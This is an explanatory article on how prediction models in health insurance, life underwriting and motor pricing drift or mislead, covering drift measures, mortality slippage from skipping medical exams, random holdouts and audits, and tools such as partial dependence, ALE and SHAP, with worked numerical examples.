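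Ji and colleagues tried two repairs based on which coefficients had changed, and both lowered the AUC on 2019 data. The first multiplied the 2018 model's predictions by 0.23 for heart-failure patients and by 0.33 for those with atherosclerosis, in line with the fall in each group. This reduced the AUC from 0.741 to 0.712. The second restricted the model to features with stable coefficients, which lost useful information and gave an AUC of 0.705. Only refitting helped. It raised the AUC to 0.760 but had to wait for new outcomes.

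### An old model's fall in score

Researchers more often measure drift by following one model over time:

AUC of last year's model on last year's data − AUC of last year's model on this year's data

Ji and colleagues applied this measure to the same 1,010 tasks. It flagged only 37 of the 98 that met their definition of shift, along with 35 that did not.

One of the 35 was a slow blood-clotting result in 2018. The 2017 model's score fell that year, but a new model did no better, so the result had probably become harder to predict. Colonoscopies in 2020 were among the 61. Their frequency had fallen from 1.2% to 0.8%. The 2019 model scored higher in 2020 than in 2019, but a new model scored higher still, so the old model's score alone would not have shown that it was out of date.

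Tracking the old model's accuracy shows whether its predictions have become less accurate for any reason, which an insurer that relies on them needs to know even when refitting would not help. It also requires less new data than comparing the old model with a new one, since there is no second model to train. The comparison is the better guide to whether refitting is worthwhile. Neither measure can be calculated until outcomes are known, which took three months in this study.

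### The finding that 91% of models degrade

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) applied four types of model to 32 datasets and observed degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations, a much-quoted figure. The datasets covered 11 share prices, flight delays at 15 airports, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, and the temperature and humidity in Basel, but none came from insurance.

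Vela and colleagues trained each model on one year of data and tested it at random later dates. They divided its mean squared error at the later date by its mean squared error at the time of training. This ratio has the same weakness as the fall in AUC, because it doesn't compare the old model with a new one. Suppose a model predicts a share price of $100 with a typical error of 2%, or $2. If the price doubles and the error stays at 2%, the squared error rises from 4 to 16. The ratio is then 4, even though a new model might do no better.

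However, the choice of measure cannot explain the whole difference between 91% and 9.7%. When Ji and colleagues followed old models in a similar way, they flagged only 72 of 1,010 tasks (7.1%). They required a statistically significant change of more than 0.01 after one year, while Vela and colleagues followed some models for several years and gave no numerical cut-off for degradation. Vela and colleagues' examples include models whose typical error stayed low while the spread of errors grew.

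A cut-off matters because enough data will reveal any change, however small, as Heinrichs (2023) points out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*. He proposes raising an alarm only when performance moves beyond a preset tolerance, such as one percentage point of accuracy. He also repeats the 91% figure as a finding about neural networks, but they were only one of the four model types.

Vela and colleagues found that models trained on the same data degraded differently over time. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after about a year, while a penalised linear regression remained accurate. Both were exposed to the same changes in the data, so those changes alone cannot explain the failure. This result is more useful than the 91% figure, which is not an estimate of how many insurance models will need replacing.

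### Covariate shift or concept drift

An analyst can find out which kind of shift lowers a model's accuracy by changing the mix of patients first and then the relation between their records and outcomes. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of healthy patients and 30% of sick ones, and 20% of patients are sick. Its average error rate is 14%. If the share of sick patients rises to 40%, the error rate rises to 18%. If the relation between records and outcomes then changes so that the model is wrong about 35% of sick patients, the error rate rises to 20%. Covariate shift accounts for four points of the increase and concept drift for two. Singh and colleagues test for both effects within subgroups, and the two may affect different patients.

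Researchers have not settled which effect is usually larger in tabular data, the rows and columns that insurers use. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes concept drift as prevalent in such data because important variables are missing. The 7,650 shifts it tests are differences between places rather than changes over time.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, reached a more tentative conclusion in the other direction. They assembled 15 prediction tasks in which accuracy fell by 1 to 34 percentage points on data from a different group, such as another region or type of insurance. Accuracy tended to fall more when the frequency of the outcome differed more between the groups, with a correlation of about 0.7. Covariate shift seemed to explain more of the remaining loss than concept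 drift did, but they called this finding exploratory. They chose only tasks in which models lost accuracy, so the collection is not evidence of how often models do.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) measured covariate shift and concept drift in eight of these datasets and found both in all eight. Its values are an unreliable guide to the size of the shifts, because it reports about 2 for concept drift in seven datasets, and the measure cannot exceed 1 for a yes/no outcome. The values for covariate shift are much smaller, from 0.02 to 0.22. None of these studies counts how often models in use fail for either reason.

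Reddy and colleagues attribute the mixture to hidden variables that affect both the inputs and the outcome, and suggest adding variables that carry information about them. The consultation model had no such variable, because its inputs did not include the patient's plan. Adding the plan would have made the change easier to locate in 2019, but not easier to predict. Even a feature recording whether the insurer paid for the code would not have helped if the insurer had paid for every member in the training data, because the model could not have learned what happens when payment stops.

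## Life insurance without medical exams, where deaths take decades to report

Independence Blue Cross could check its predictions after three months, but a life insurer may wait decades, because most people who buy a policy at 35 are still alive at 65. American life insurers have changed how they select customers since about 2012, and too few customers have died to tell whether the new method works. In the meantime, insurers rely on examining a random sample of customers more closely.

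### How an applicant skips the exam

In full underwriting, the applicant gives blood and urine samples and has a physical exam. An underwriter, who judges risks for the insurer, then assigns a risk class or declines the application. The healthiest people get "preferred" rates, the next group gets "standard" rates, and people with serious conditions pay "substandard" rates. Smokers have their own classes.

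In accelerated underwriting, the insurer waives the samples and the exam for applicants who look healthy on other evidence. Applicants report their weight, smoking and medical history on an electronic form. The insurer looks up their prescriptions, driving record and earlier insurance applications, and feeds everything into a set of rules or a predictive model. *2022 Accelerated Underwriting Practices Survey Report* (Klein and Li, 2023) found that half of 24 insurers used a single algorithm both to choose who skips the tests and to assign the risk class. In 2025, an average of 59% of applications qualified for the accelerated path, according to a survey of 30 insurers by the reinsurer Gen Re, which takes over part of other insurers' risks for a share of the premiums.

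Insurers often charge the same prices for accelerated underwriting, which skips the medical exam, as for full underwriting. They based those prices on deaths among people whose blood they had tested, but now apply them to people who merely say they don't smoke. Insurers have therefore caused their own concept drift, because "preferred" customers now have a higher risk of death than preferred customers did before. Some of the new customers would have been declined under the old tests. Insurers do not track the people they decline, as PartnerRe's *Surprise Findings* (2026) notes, so their records contain almost nothing about how long such customers live.

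### Too few deaths to count

Accelerated policies are recent, and they go disproportionately to young and healthy people. One insurer in Klein and Li's survey had one death claim in 2019, one in 2020 and six in 2021. Another had 14 deaths over the whole period, and some insurers had none.

Suppose an insurer has 20,000 accelerated policies and expects one death per 1,000 policies a year, or 20 deaths. If mortality is 15% higher than expected, there will be about 23. Chance alone typically moves a count of 20 by four or five, so after one year the insurer couldn't distinguish the three extra deaths from chance. The excess would be twice the typical chance variation only after about 180 expected deaths, which this portfolio would take nine years to reach. During that time, the insurer would keep selling policies under the same rules.

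The assumed death rate is realistic. One of PartnerRe's datasets, which covers nine million applicants who took laboratory tests, has 0.84 recorded deaths per 1,000 years of exposure, although the death records are incomplete.

The worst underwriting mistakes may show up sooner. PartnerRe found that among people with very high levels of the liver enzyme GGT, who would normally be declined, excess mortality was highest just after they applied. For extreme obesity, the excess stayed roughly constant. But early deaths from such mistakes are still few, and an insurer can't easily distinguish them from bad luck.

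Even counting the deaths correctly is difficult. Swiss Re's *Accelerated Underwriting in Focus* reports that some insurers struggle to identify accelerated policies in their claims systems, and that Covid-19 disrupted the usual mortality studies. In July 2025, the Society of Actuaries Research Institute's *2018-24 Individual Life Mortality Experience Study Data Request* asked insurers for data on deaths going back to 2018, including whether each policyholder had given a fluid sample. In 2026, PartnerRe still considered credible direct measurements "many years away".

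### Checking a random sample

A random holdout is an applicant whom the insurer would have accepted without tests but picks by chance for full underwriting. The insurer first runs the application through all its rules and records the class it would have offered. It then randomly selects, say, one in ten of the accepted applicants to give samples and have an exam. An underwriter assigns a class using the added evidence, and the insurer compares it with the recorded class. Munich Re's *Random holdouts* recommends selecting holdouts only after the rules have run. Selecting them earlier would include applicants whom the rules would have sent for tests anyway.

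In a post-issue audit, the insurer picks policies at random after selling them and requests a statement from the customer's doctor or an electronic health record. An underwriter uses it to decide which class the customer should have had. If the customer concealed something important, the insurer may cancel the policy. In Klein and Li's survey, insurers held out an average of 4% of eligible applications in 2022 and audited 6%.

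Insurers also run targeted checks, for example on the clients of an agent with a poor record. These find more errors per check but reveal little about other customers. If 30% of one agent's clients conceal a condition and 5% of all customers do, auditing only that agent's clients gives an estimate six times the true rate. If the insurer instead audits a random tenth of all customers, the error rate in that sample differs from the rate among the other nine-tenths only by chance.

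Chance still matters because the most expensive errors are rare. Swiss Re found that 1.8 in 100 accelerated policies went to people whom the insurer should have declined or postponed. A sample of 500 would contain about nine such people, but could easily contain six or twelve. Munich Re suggests several hundred to 1,000 holdouts a year, a number that is difficult for a small insurer to reach.

### From misclassified applicants to a percentage

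Mortality slippage is the percentage by which expected mortality in the correct risk classes exceeds expected mortality in the assigned ones. *Thoughts on How an Actuarial Control Cycle can Apply to Accelerated Underwriting* (Morant, 2019) gives an example with 86 accepted applicants. Relative mortality compares each class with a standard mortality table.

| Correct class | Relative mortality | Assigned preferred | Assigned standard | Assigned smoker |
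|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 80% | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard | 125% | 6 | 26 | 0 |
| Smoker | 200% | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Substandard | 250% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Decline | 500% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The insurer assigned 49 people to preferred, 29 to standard and 8 to smoker. Its prices therefore assume a total of:

49 × 0.80 + 29 × 1.25 + 8 × 2.00 = 91.45

The correct classes give:

40 × 0.80 + 32 × 1.25 + 8 × 2.00 + 3 × 2.50 + 3 × 5.00 = 110.5

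Slippage is 110.5 / 91.45 − 1, or about 21%. If the insurer had declined the three people in the bottom row, slippage would have been only 9%, so the result depends heavily on the mortality assumed for people who should have been declined. Swiss Re uses 500%, PartnerRe estimates an average of 550%, and Klein and Li use 600%, which would raise slippage here to 24%.

Hu and Pickett (2026), in *Hidden Assumptions Behind Insurance Mortality Slippage Estimates*, point out that the slippage percentage combines two different problems. When the insurer puts a standard customer in the preferred class, the number of deaths doesn't change but the insurer collects too little premium, which it can correct by tightening the criteria for the preferred class. When it accepts someone it should have declined, more of its policyholders die.

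The calculation also assumes that full underwriting judges every applicant correctly. It ignores people whom the new method rejects but full underwriting would have accepted, although some of them may have risks that blood tests miss. Such choices can change the result considerably. According to RGA's *The danger of keeping it too simple with digital underwriting evidence*, a simple reading of one study of electronic health records put the mortality reduction from using them at 38%, while a more detailed analysis put it at 14% to 27%.

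A percentage also doesn't show how much money an insurer is losing. Hu and Kocisak (2026), in *Measuring Mortality Slippage in Accelerated Underwriting*, propose a second measure, the added present value of death benefits. This is the extra amount the insurer expects to pay in claims because of an error, discounted to today's money. In their example, a 35-year-old man who doesn't use tobacco buys a 20-year policy for $250,000. The insurer classes him as super preferred when he should be standard, which adds $69 to the present value of its expected claims.

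Hu and Kocisak argue that the right measure depends on why the insurer skips the tests. If the aim is to save on underwriting, the insurer should compare the added claims and the savings in dollars. If one customer in five had the $69 error and the rest were classified correctly, the average cost would be about $14 per policy, and skipping the tests would pay if it saved more than that. If the aim is to sell more policies, Hu and Kocisak prefer the percentage, because it expresses slippage as the cost of a sales promotion. Older customers with larger policies cost the insurer more dollars at the same percentage, but they also pay higher premiums. Extra sales help only if the policies remain profitable after slippage.

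### What 33,000 checks found

Seeman and Herzog (2024), in *Accelerated Underwriting*, pooled random holdouts and audits from insurers that work with their employer, the reinsurer Munich Re. The data cover more than 33,000 people who applied to 30 programmes between 2013 and 2023. In 81% of cases, the underwriter with fuller evidence chose the same class as the accelerated process. Slippage was 12% in the holdouts and 15% in the audits. They weight each case by the present value of its expected claims, rather than counting all cases equally as in the example above.

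Of more than 1,400 confirmed tobacco users in the data, 40% had not disclosed their habit. This figure covers only people who qualified to skip the tests, not all smokers who apply for life insurance. The true figure for this group may be higher, because doctors' records often omit smoking. Holdouts, which usually include a test for a by-product of nicotine, found a rate of concealment 1.5 times as high as audits did.

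Swiss Re pooled more than 37,000 checks and found a similar average slippage of about 15%. Policies that insurers should have declined or postponed account for 40% of it, and undisclosed tobacco use for another 20%. Slippage ranges from about 5% to over 30% across programmes, so an insurer cannot safely use the average to set its own prices.

Insurers' own estimates tend to be somewhat lower. The 20 insurers that answered Klein and Li's question expected accelerated policies to have 9% higher mortality on average in 2022. In Gen Re's 2025 survey, 66% of companies estimated their slippage at 6% to 15%. None of these figures comes from comparing predicted with actual deaths.

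The reinsurers have a commercial interest in the subject. Swiss Re's article recommends its own software for reading medical records, and RGA's articles advertise help with designing accelerated programmes. A high estimate of slippage makes such services more attractive. But reinsurers also pay part of the claims, so they have good reason to measure slippage accurately.

### Why holdouts and audits disagree

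The two methods give different results even on average, and the two largest comparisons disagree about which finds more slippage.

| | Holdouts | Audits |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re: same class | 77% | 86% |
| Munich Re: slippage | 12% | 15% |
| Klein and Li, 2022: same class | 71% | 86% |
| Klein and Li, 2022: slippage | 17% | 9% |

In Munich Re's data, audits of doctors' records found fewer errors than blood tests and measurements did, but more slippage. *Misclassification reasons driving mortality slippage in accelerated underwriting* attributes this to the kind of error each method finds. Blood tests and measurements reveal high cholesterol or a few extra kilograms, which often move a person by only one or two classes. A doctor's records may reveal drug abuse or an old diagnosis that would have led the insurer to decline the application. These records can contain more than full underwriting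 would have found, so an audit may also overstate the slippage.

Holdouts also include nine times as many people who belonged in a better class than they were assigned, and these people lower the average. Swiss Re doubts that insurers should count them in full. A healthy applicant who receives a poor offer will probably buy from a competitor, so the insurer never collects the extra premium that would offset its other mistakes.

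Klein and Li's opposite result may only reflect differences between the companies sampled, since 15 provided holdout results for 2022 and only six provided audits. Their estimates also weight every company equally, and the holdout figures range from −4% to 70%. At an assumed mortality of 600%, the 2% of holdouts whom insurers should have declined or postponed contribute ten of the 17 percentage points.

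Withdrawals are a more serious problem for holdouts. In a 2022 Munich Re survey, an average of 10% of applicants withdrew after learning they had to take the tests. Swiss Re has observed rates from 10% to well over 30%. Some withdraw because the tests are inconvenient, and others because the tests would reveal what they left off the form.

Suppose an insurer holds out 1,000 applicants, 20 of whom should be declined, and 100 of the 1,000 withdraw. If people withdraw regardless of their health, about 18 of the remaining 900 should be declined, and the estimated share stays at 2%. If half of the 20 withdraw, only 10 of the remaining 900 should be declined, and the estimated share falls to 1.1%. If applicants who should be declined have a relative mortality of 500%, compared with 100% for the average accepted customer, the measured slippage they cause falls from 8 percentage points to 4.4.

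The insurer can't tell from the number of withdrawals which of these happened. A rate of 10% is not suspicious in itself, since Klein and Li found that 15% of fully underwritten applicants withdraw. The insurer drew the sample at random, but the people who complete the tests may not be a random sample of those who would have bought policies.

Audits avoid this problem because the customer already has the policy and does not need to take a test. But they work only for people with medical records. Young men who rarely see a doctor may have no useful record, and leaving them out can bias an audit too. Seeman and Herzog therefore recommend using both methods.

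### How applicants and agents respond

Before starting a programme, an insurer can apply its new rules to past applicants whose blood tests it already has. Morant explains that this tends to underestimate slippage because those applicants expected a test when they filled in the form, so they had less reason to hide that they smoked. Actuaries call this the sentinel effect. Once the programme is running, applicants and agents learn that many people are not tested, and some applicants answer less truthfully. People who expect to fail a blood test may also apply when they otherwise would not have.

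Neither response can appear in the old applications, because the new programme causes both. Morant calls the effect on mortality very difficult to estimate in advance. Insurers can measure it with random holdouts once the programme has started, since applicants fill in the form before they learn that they have to take the tests.

This changes the risk behind the same answers. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of 1,000 applicants smoke. If 20 of them conceal it, 2.2% of declared non-smokers actually smoke, and if 40 conceal it, 4.3% do. With relative mortality of 275% for tobacco users, Swiss Re's figure, and 100% for real non-smokers, the average for declared non-smokers rises from about 104% to 107%. The rules still give them the same class. This is concept drift, even though the applicants and their health are the same.

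The number of declared smokers would meanwhile fall from 80 to 60. Swiss Re advises insurers to look for such changes, because a sharp fall in offers at smoker rates probably doesn't mean that fewer smokers are applying. By monitoring the answers, insurers can suspect early that more people are lying, but they can confirm it only with a test or a medical record.

Direct evidence of such responses is limited. Nine insurers compared the two kinds of policy for Klein and Li in 2021. Six reported about as much material misrepresentation in accelerated policies as in fully underwritten ones, and three reported more. Six of 21 insurers said their applicants' characteristics had changed since they introduced accelerated underwriting, and one of these six found its 2022 applicants much less healthy.

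Holdouts also discourage false answers, because any applicant might have to take the tests. Insurers often reduce the share of holdouts as they become more confident in a programme. This could weaken the deterrent and make the resulting slippage harder to measure.

### Rising slippage and changing programmes

Seeman and Herzog report that aggregate slippage rose over their 11 years of data. Worse disclosure could explain this, but so could new programmes with higher slippage, just as an influx of young drivers raises a motor portfolio's average claim frequency.

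To separate these explanations, Seeman and Herzog looked at individual programmes with data for consecutive years. More of them had rising slippage than falling, so new programmes do not explain the whole trend. The share of tobacco users who concealed their habit also rose in the combined data, but about as many individual programmes had a falling share as a rising one. Seeman and Herzog attribute that rise mainly to the changing mix of insurers. Munich Re's follow-up article links it to growing awareness of policies without fluid tests, but the results for individual programmes do not support this.

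Swiss Re also tried to keep the set of companies comparable by leaving out those with data for only the most recent years. Slippage still worsened in the last few years, although this analysis covers fewer than half of the companies in its data. Swiss Re says the likely reasons are that customers and agents know more about accelerated underwriting and that insurers have let a larger share of applicants skip the tests. On average, programmes that accelerate more than 50% of eligible applicants have twice the slippage of those that accelerate less than 40%.

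Slippage within one programme can therefore rise because the insurer loosened its rules, even if applicants are as honest as before. To check this, an insurer could apply its old rules to the holdouts from both years and compare only the people who would have qualified under them. If slippage rose in that group too, looser rules could not explain the rise there, and the insurer would have better evidence that applicants or agents had changed their behaviour. Neither Munich Re nor Swiss Re reports such a comparison.

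## Inspecting a motor claims model before it is used

A motor insurer must wait a year or more after setting its prices to learn whether they were right, though a life insurer waits longer. In the meantime, it can examine the model by entering the details of any driver, including drivers unlike any it has insured, into the pricing formula and seeing the prediction.

### Drivers beyond the edge of the data

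Suppose an insurer rates drivers by a bonus-malus score, which rises after claims and falls after claim-free years. Every driver in the model's training data has a score between 50 and 100, and a driver with a score of 130 now applies. The prediction for this driver depends on the type of model.

If a GLM has a coefficient of 0.02 per point, its prediction for a driver with a score of 130 is exp(0.02 × 30) = exp(0.6) = 1.82 times its prediction for a similar driver at 100. Each extra point raises the prediction by about 2%, however far the score lies from the data.

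A tree ensemble such as XGBoost adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree sorts drivers by yes/no questions, such as whether the score is above 92, and gives everyone in the same final group the same value. Since the training data contain nobody above 100, no tree has a split there. A driver at 130 lands in the same groups as a driver at 100 and gets the same prediction.

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units (rectified linear units), which output zero until their input reaches a threshold and then rise in a straight line. Adding such units together gives a chain of straight pieces. A very small network might have this formula:

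log(predicted frequency) = c + 0.01 × max(0, score − 50) + 0.03 × max(0, score − 90)

The logarithm of the prediction rises by 0.01 per point up to a score of 90 and by 0.04 per point after that. The last piece continues beyond 100, so at 130 the logarithm is 1.2 higher than at 100 and the prediction is exp(1.2) = 3.32 times as high. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (Laub, Pho and Wong, 2025) uses a close variant of these units and an exponential output, so its curves would extend in the same way.

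If the true frequency rises by 1% per point above 100, the new driver's risk is 1.35 times that of a driver at 100.

| Model | Prediction at 130 relative to 100 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| GLM | 1.82 | 35% too high |
| Tree ensemble | 1.00 | 26% too low |
| ReLU network | 3.32 | 146% too high |

The GLM carries a trend too far, as it did with the $597,000 claim for a 75-year-old. The network does too, and its slope comes only from drivers between 90 and 100, who may be few. In most networks that slope also varies with the driver's other rating factors. The tree ensemble misses any further rise in risk. This may be the most expensive of the three errors, because drivers tend to accept quotes that are too low and reject quotes that are too high.

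How an actuary prepares the inputs can change this behaviour. In *Model Transparency and Interpretability*, Delcaillau, Ly and colleagues (2022) fitted a GLM and XGBoost to a French portfolio of more than 600,000 motor policies. They grouped drivers into age bands for the GLM because young and old drivers both claim frequently, and a single age coefficient can only make the prediction rise or fall across all ages. The last band starts at 71, so the GLM predicts the same claim frequency at 95 as at 75 for otherwise identical drivers, as a tree might.

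### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

An actuary can read a GLM's behaviour from its coefficients. XGBoost has too many trees for that, so analysts summarise it with curves. The simplest is partial dependence, the average prediction when every policyholder has the same value s of one factor:

PD(s) = (1/n) × Σ f(s, other factors of policyholder i)

Here f is the model and n is the number of policyholders. To find the value for age 19, the analyst sets everyone's age to 19, leaves their cars, addresses and bonus-malus scores unchanged, and averages the predictions. Repeating this for each age produces the curve. On the French data, XGBoost's curve for driver age has the expected U shape. Its curve for car age is highest for new cars, which is less obvious. Delcaillau and colleagues suggest that this is because older drivers have more claims and also replace their cars more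 often, but they could not confirm this with their data.

The method can give badly wrong results when two factors are correlated. In this invented portfolio, the model uses the driver's age and years since passing the driving test. Frequencies are in claims per 100 years of exposure.

| Age | Years since test | Share of portfolio | Predicted frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | Under 10 | 20% | 10 |
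| 25 or over | Under 10 | 10% | 8 |
| 25 or over | 10 or more | 70% | 5 |
| Under 25 | 10 or more | 0% | 20 |

Nobody can belong to the last group, so there were no claims data to correct the model's prediction of 20, but partial dependence still includes that prediction in its average. The average is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 17 with everyone's age set to under 25, and 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 5 = 5.9 with everyone aged 25 or over. The curve therefore makes young drivers look almost three times as risky as older ones, although the model predicts only 25% more claims for them than for older drivers who are equally new to driving.

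Accumulated local effects, or ALE, avoid such combinations by changing each policyholder's value only slightly. The analyst divides the factor's range into short intervals. For each policyholder in an interval, the analyst calculates the prediction at the upper end and at the lower end, leaving the other factors alone, and averages the differences. Adding these averages from left to right gives the curve:

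ALE(s) = Σ over intervals up to s of average[f(upper end, other factors) − f(lower end, other factors)] − constant

The constant centres the curve on zero. In the example, the policyholders aged between 24 and 26 have all been driving for less than ten years. Changing their age from 24 to 26 lowers their prediction from 10 to 8, so the curve falls by 2 instead of 11.

Both methods can hide an effect that differs between groups. In a simulation by Delcaillau and colleagues, one input raises the outcome by 5 per unit in half of the cases and lowers it by 5 per unit in the other half. Its partial dependence curve is nearly flat, as if the input did not matter, and an ALE curve would be flat too. The cause is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on another. Delcaillau and colleagues attribute the flat curve to correlation between the inputs, but they generated the inputs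 independently. Drawing a separate curve for each group would show the two opposite effects.

ALE has a further drawback for an insurer worried about distribution shift. It leaves out combinations of feature values that no policyholder has. Some of these are impossible, but others describe customers the insurer may attract next year. A smooth ALE curve doesn't show how the model will price these customers, so the actuary has to enter their combinations into the model one by one.

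### SHAP values for a single driver

Delcaillau and colleagues also examined the prediction for one 19-year-old with a new car and a bonus-malus score of 125. The GLM predicted 0.86 claims a year and XGBoost 0.94, more than each model predicted for 99% of the training data. SHAP values divide the gap between such a prediction and the portfolio average among the rating factors. The value for factor j is:

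φ(j) = Σ over S of [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)]

S is any set of factors that does not include j, |S| is the number of factors in it, and p is the number of factors in the model. v(S) is the average prediction when the factors in S have this driver's values and the rest vary as they do in the portfolio. The formula amounts to filling in the driver's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change each value makes to the prediction.

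Suppose a model with two factors predicts these claims per 100 years of exposure, and a quarter of the portfolio belongs to each group.

| | Low-powered car | Powerful car |
|---|---|---|
| Older driver | 6 | 10 |
| Young driver | 8 | 16 |

The average prediction is 10, and the prediction for a young driver with a powerful car is 16. Filling in age first raises the prediction from 10 to 12, and then adding the car raises it to 16. Filling in the car first raises it from 10 to 13, and then adding age raises it to 16. Age therefore contributes 2 in one order and 3 in the other, so its SHAP value is the average of the two, 2.5. The car contributes 4 and 3, so its SHAP value is 3.5.

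SHAP values depend on the portfolio as well as the model. If the share of young drivers rises from 50% to 80% in both columns, the average rises to 11.2 and the SHAP value of age for the same driver falls from 2.5 to 1.0. This complicates tracking SHAP values after launch.

Correlated factors cause trouble here too. Analysts can calculate v(S) in two ways. The "interventional" way draws values for the unknown factors from the whole portfolio, so it includes under-25s with ten years of driving, as partial dependence does. The "observational" way draws them only from policyholders who share the known values, which avoids impossible drivers but can give credit to a factor the model does not use. For example, if a model uses only the years since the driving test, age still receives part of the credit, because a 19-year-old must have passed recently. Avanzi, Dong and colleagues (2024) warn in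 *Distributional Refinement Network* that such methods often assume independent factors and can therefore mislead.

SHAP values also don't show whether a driver lies outside the data. For a GLM, a feature's SHAP value on the logarithmic scale is its coefficient times its distance from the average. If the average score is 60 and the coefficient is 0.02, the SHAP value is 0.8 at a score of 100 and 1.4 at 130. Both values correctly describe the formula, but the insurer has claims data to support only the first.

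### Pricing models that an actuary can read

Some newer models don't need SHAP because their formula is already a sum of separate curves:

log(prediction) = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + …

Each curve can take almost any shape, and the model may include some terms for pairs of factors. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds its curves from small trees. Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert (2025), in *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance*, tested it on French claims for accidental damage from 2012 to 2021. For severity, the EBM with pair terms had the lowest test error of ten models, by a small margin. Without pair terms, the EBM's curves match the interventional SHAP values exactly. XGBoost and one of the neural networks had interactions among as many as eight factors, which ordinary SHAP values cannot show separately.

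Laub and colleagues build a similar model from small neural networks, one for each factor or pair. The actuary can require that the prediction never falls as a given factor rises. For that factor, they replace the network with straight segments between fixed points and constrain the values at those points. With this constraint on the bonus-malus score, a driver with a worse record never gets a lower prediction than an otherwise identical driver. But the fixed points only cover the range of the training data, so the insurer would still have to choose what the model does at a score of 130.

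A readable curve can still be wrong. Laub and colleagues tested their model on simulated claims, for which they knew the true curves. The model smoothed away some real turning points when the data contained little noise, and its curves had bumps that the true ones lacked when the data were noisier. Even an accurate curve doesn't explain why risk differs between drivers, as the French curve for new cars illustrates. The reason for the difference determines whether the pattern will last.

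### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example of this problem comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, an American research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method produced written rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients.

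Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than average. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that this was because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. The project's logistic regression had also learned the pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing one coefficient. They assumed that the neural networks had learned it too. They could have corrected that as well, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what other patterns of this kind the networks contained.

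Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets. They trained an additive model much like the EBM on 9,847 of its 14,199 patients and tested it on the rest. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. Its curves again showed the asthma pattern, along with a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

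Testing could not have exposed the problem, because the test patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same care. The risk of death for a patient with asthma is an average over the two kinds of care:

P(death | asthma) = P(death | asthma, intensive care) × P(intensive care | asthma) + P(death | asthma, other care) × P(other care | asthma)

Suppose that 5% of patients with asthma die in intensive care and 25% die without it, and that 90% receive it. Their overall risk is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%, below the dataset's average of 11%. A model that predicts 7% is right about the test patients and would score better than one that predicts 25%, even though 25% is the risk that matters when deciding whether someone can safely stay at home. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) says that the test rewards the model for such predictions.

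If the model had decided who was admitted, it would have classed patients with asthma as low-risk and sent many of them home. In the example, the share of these patients receiving intensive care would have fallen from 90% towards zero, and their risk of death would have risen from 7% towards 25%. Using the model would have caused concept drift, as happened when life insurers stopped testing applicants' blood, and the deaths would have been the first evidence of it.

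Caruana considers the unedited model good for health insurers, which need to predict what happens to patients under the care they actually receive. The model needs repair only before it is used to guide treatment. He also advises leaving suspicious factors in the model during training and editing their curves afterwards. If the researchers had removed asthma from the data instead, a correlated input such as chronic lung disease could have picked up part of the pattern, making it harder to recognise.

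A motor insurer can create the same problem. Suppose it requires tracking devices in expensive cars, and thieves avoid those cars. A model trained on its claims would predict few thefts of expensive cars, and this prediction would hold up in any test on that insurer's data. If a manager then dropped the requirement because these cars appeared low-risk, thefts would rise but the predictions would stay the same.

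### Models with equal scores

Any accurate model of the pneumonia data would have learned the asthma pattern, but in other cases equally accurate models learn different things. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. Which of these models the user gets then depends on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers used to start training.

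In one example, D'Amour and colleagues used genetic data to predict pressure inside the eye. Many genetic variants occur together so often that it hardly matters which of them a model includes. They built 1,000 linear models, each with a different random choice from every cluster of variants. All had similar errors on British participants whose data had not been used in training. On participants from other backgrounds, the errors varied much more. A model's rank in the first group barely predicted its rank in the second (the correlation was 0.135).

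Something similar could have happened in motor insurance before the lockdowns. Suppose that in an insurer's data everyone who commutes by car drives a lot and nobody else does. Model A predicts 10 claims per 100 years for commuters and 6 for others. Model B predicts 10 for drivers with high mileage and 6 for those with low mileage. The two models make identical predictions for every driver in the test data, so their test scores are the same. Then some commuters start working from home but still describe themselves as commuters. Model A still predicts 10 for them, while model B predicts 6 because their mileage is now low.

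An actuary could have found the disagreement beforehand by running both models on a commuter with low mileage. This would have identified the customers whose price depended on an arbitrary choice, though it would not have shown which prediction was right. The disagreement is also a reason to collect new data on those customers.

There could well be such differences among the ten severity models that Krúpová and colleagues compared. Nine of the ten had errors within 0.7% of one another on the test data, although they included GLMs, tree ensembles and a neural network. The study did not examine how the models would behave on a changed portfolio. To account for this problem when selecting rating factors, Laub and colleagues train ten networks from different random starting points and average the importance of each factor, because a single network's results can vary widely.

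### A check before launch

An insurer can combine these methods into a routine that it completes before it sells a policy. The routine starts with a list of plausible changes, which has to come from people as well as data. *Black-box model risk in finance* (Cohen, Snow and Szpruch, 2021) discusses this for models that price financial options. History provides only one sequence of events, and a model fitted mostly to calm markets may do badly in turbulent ones, so banking rules require separate attention to periods of stress. For a motor insurer, the equivalents include the lockdowns, a sharp rise in repair costs, a change in the law and the loss of a competitor. The insurer should also list its own plans, such as an advertising campaign or a new type of cover.

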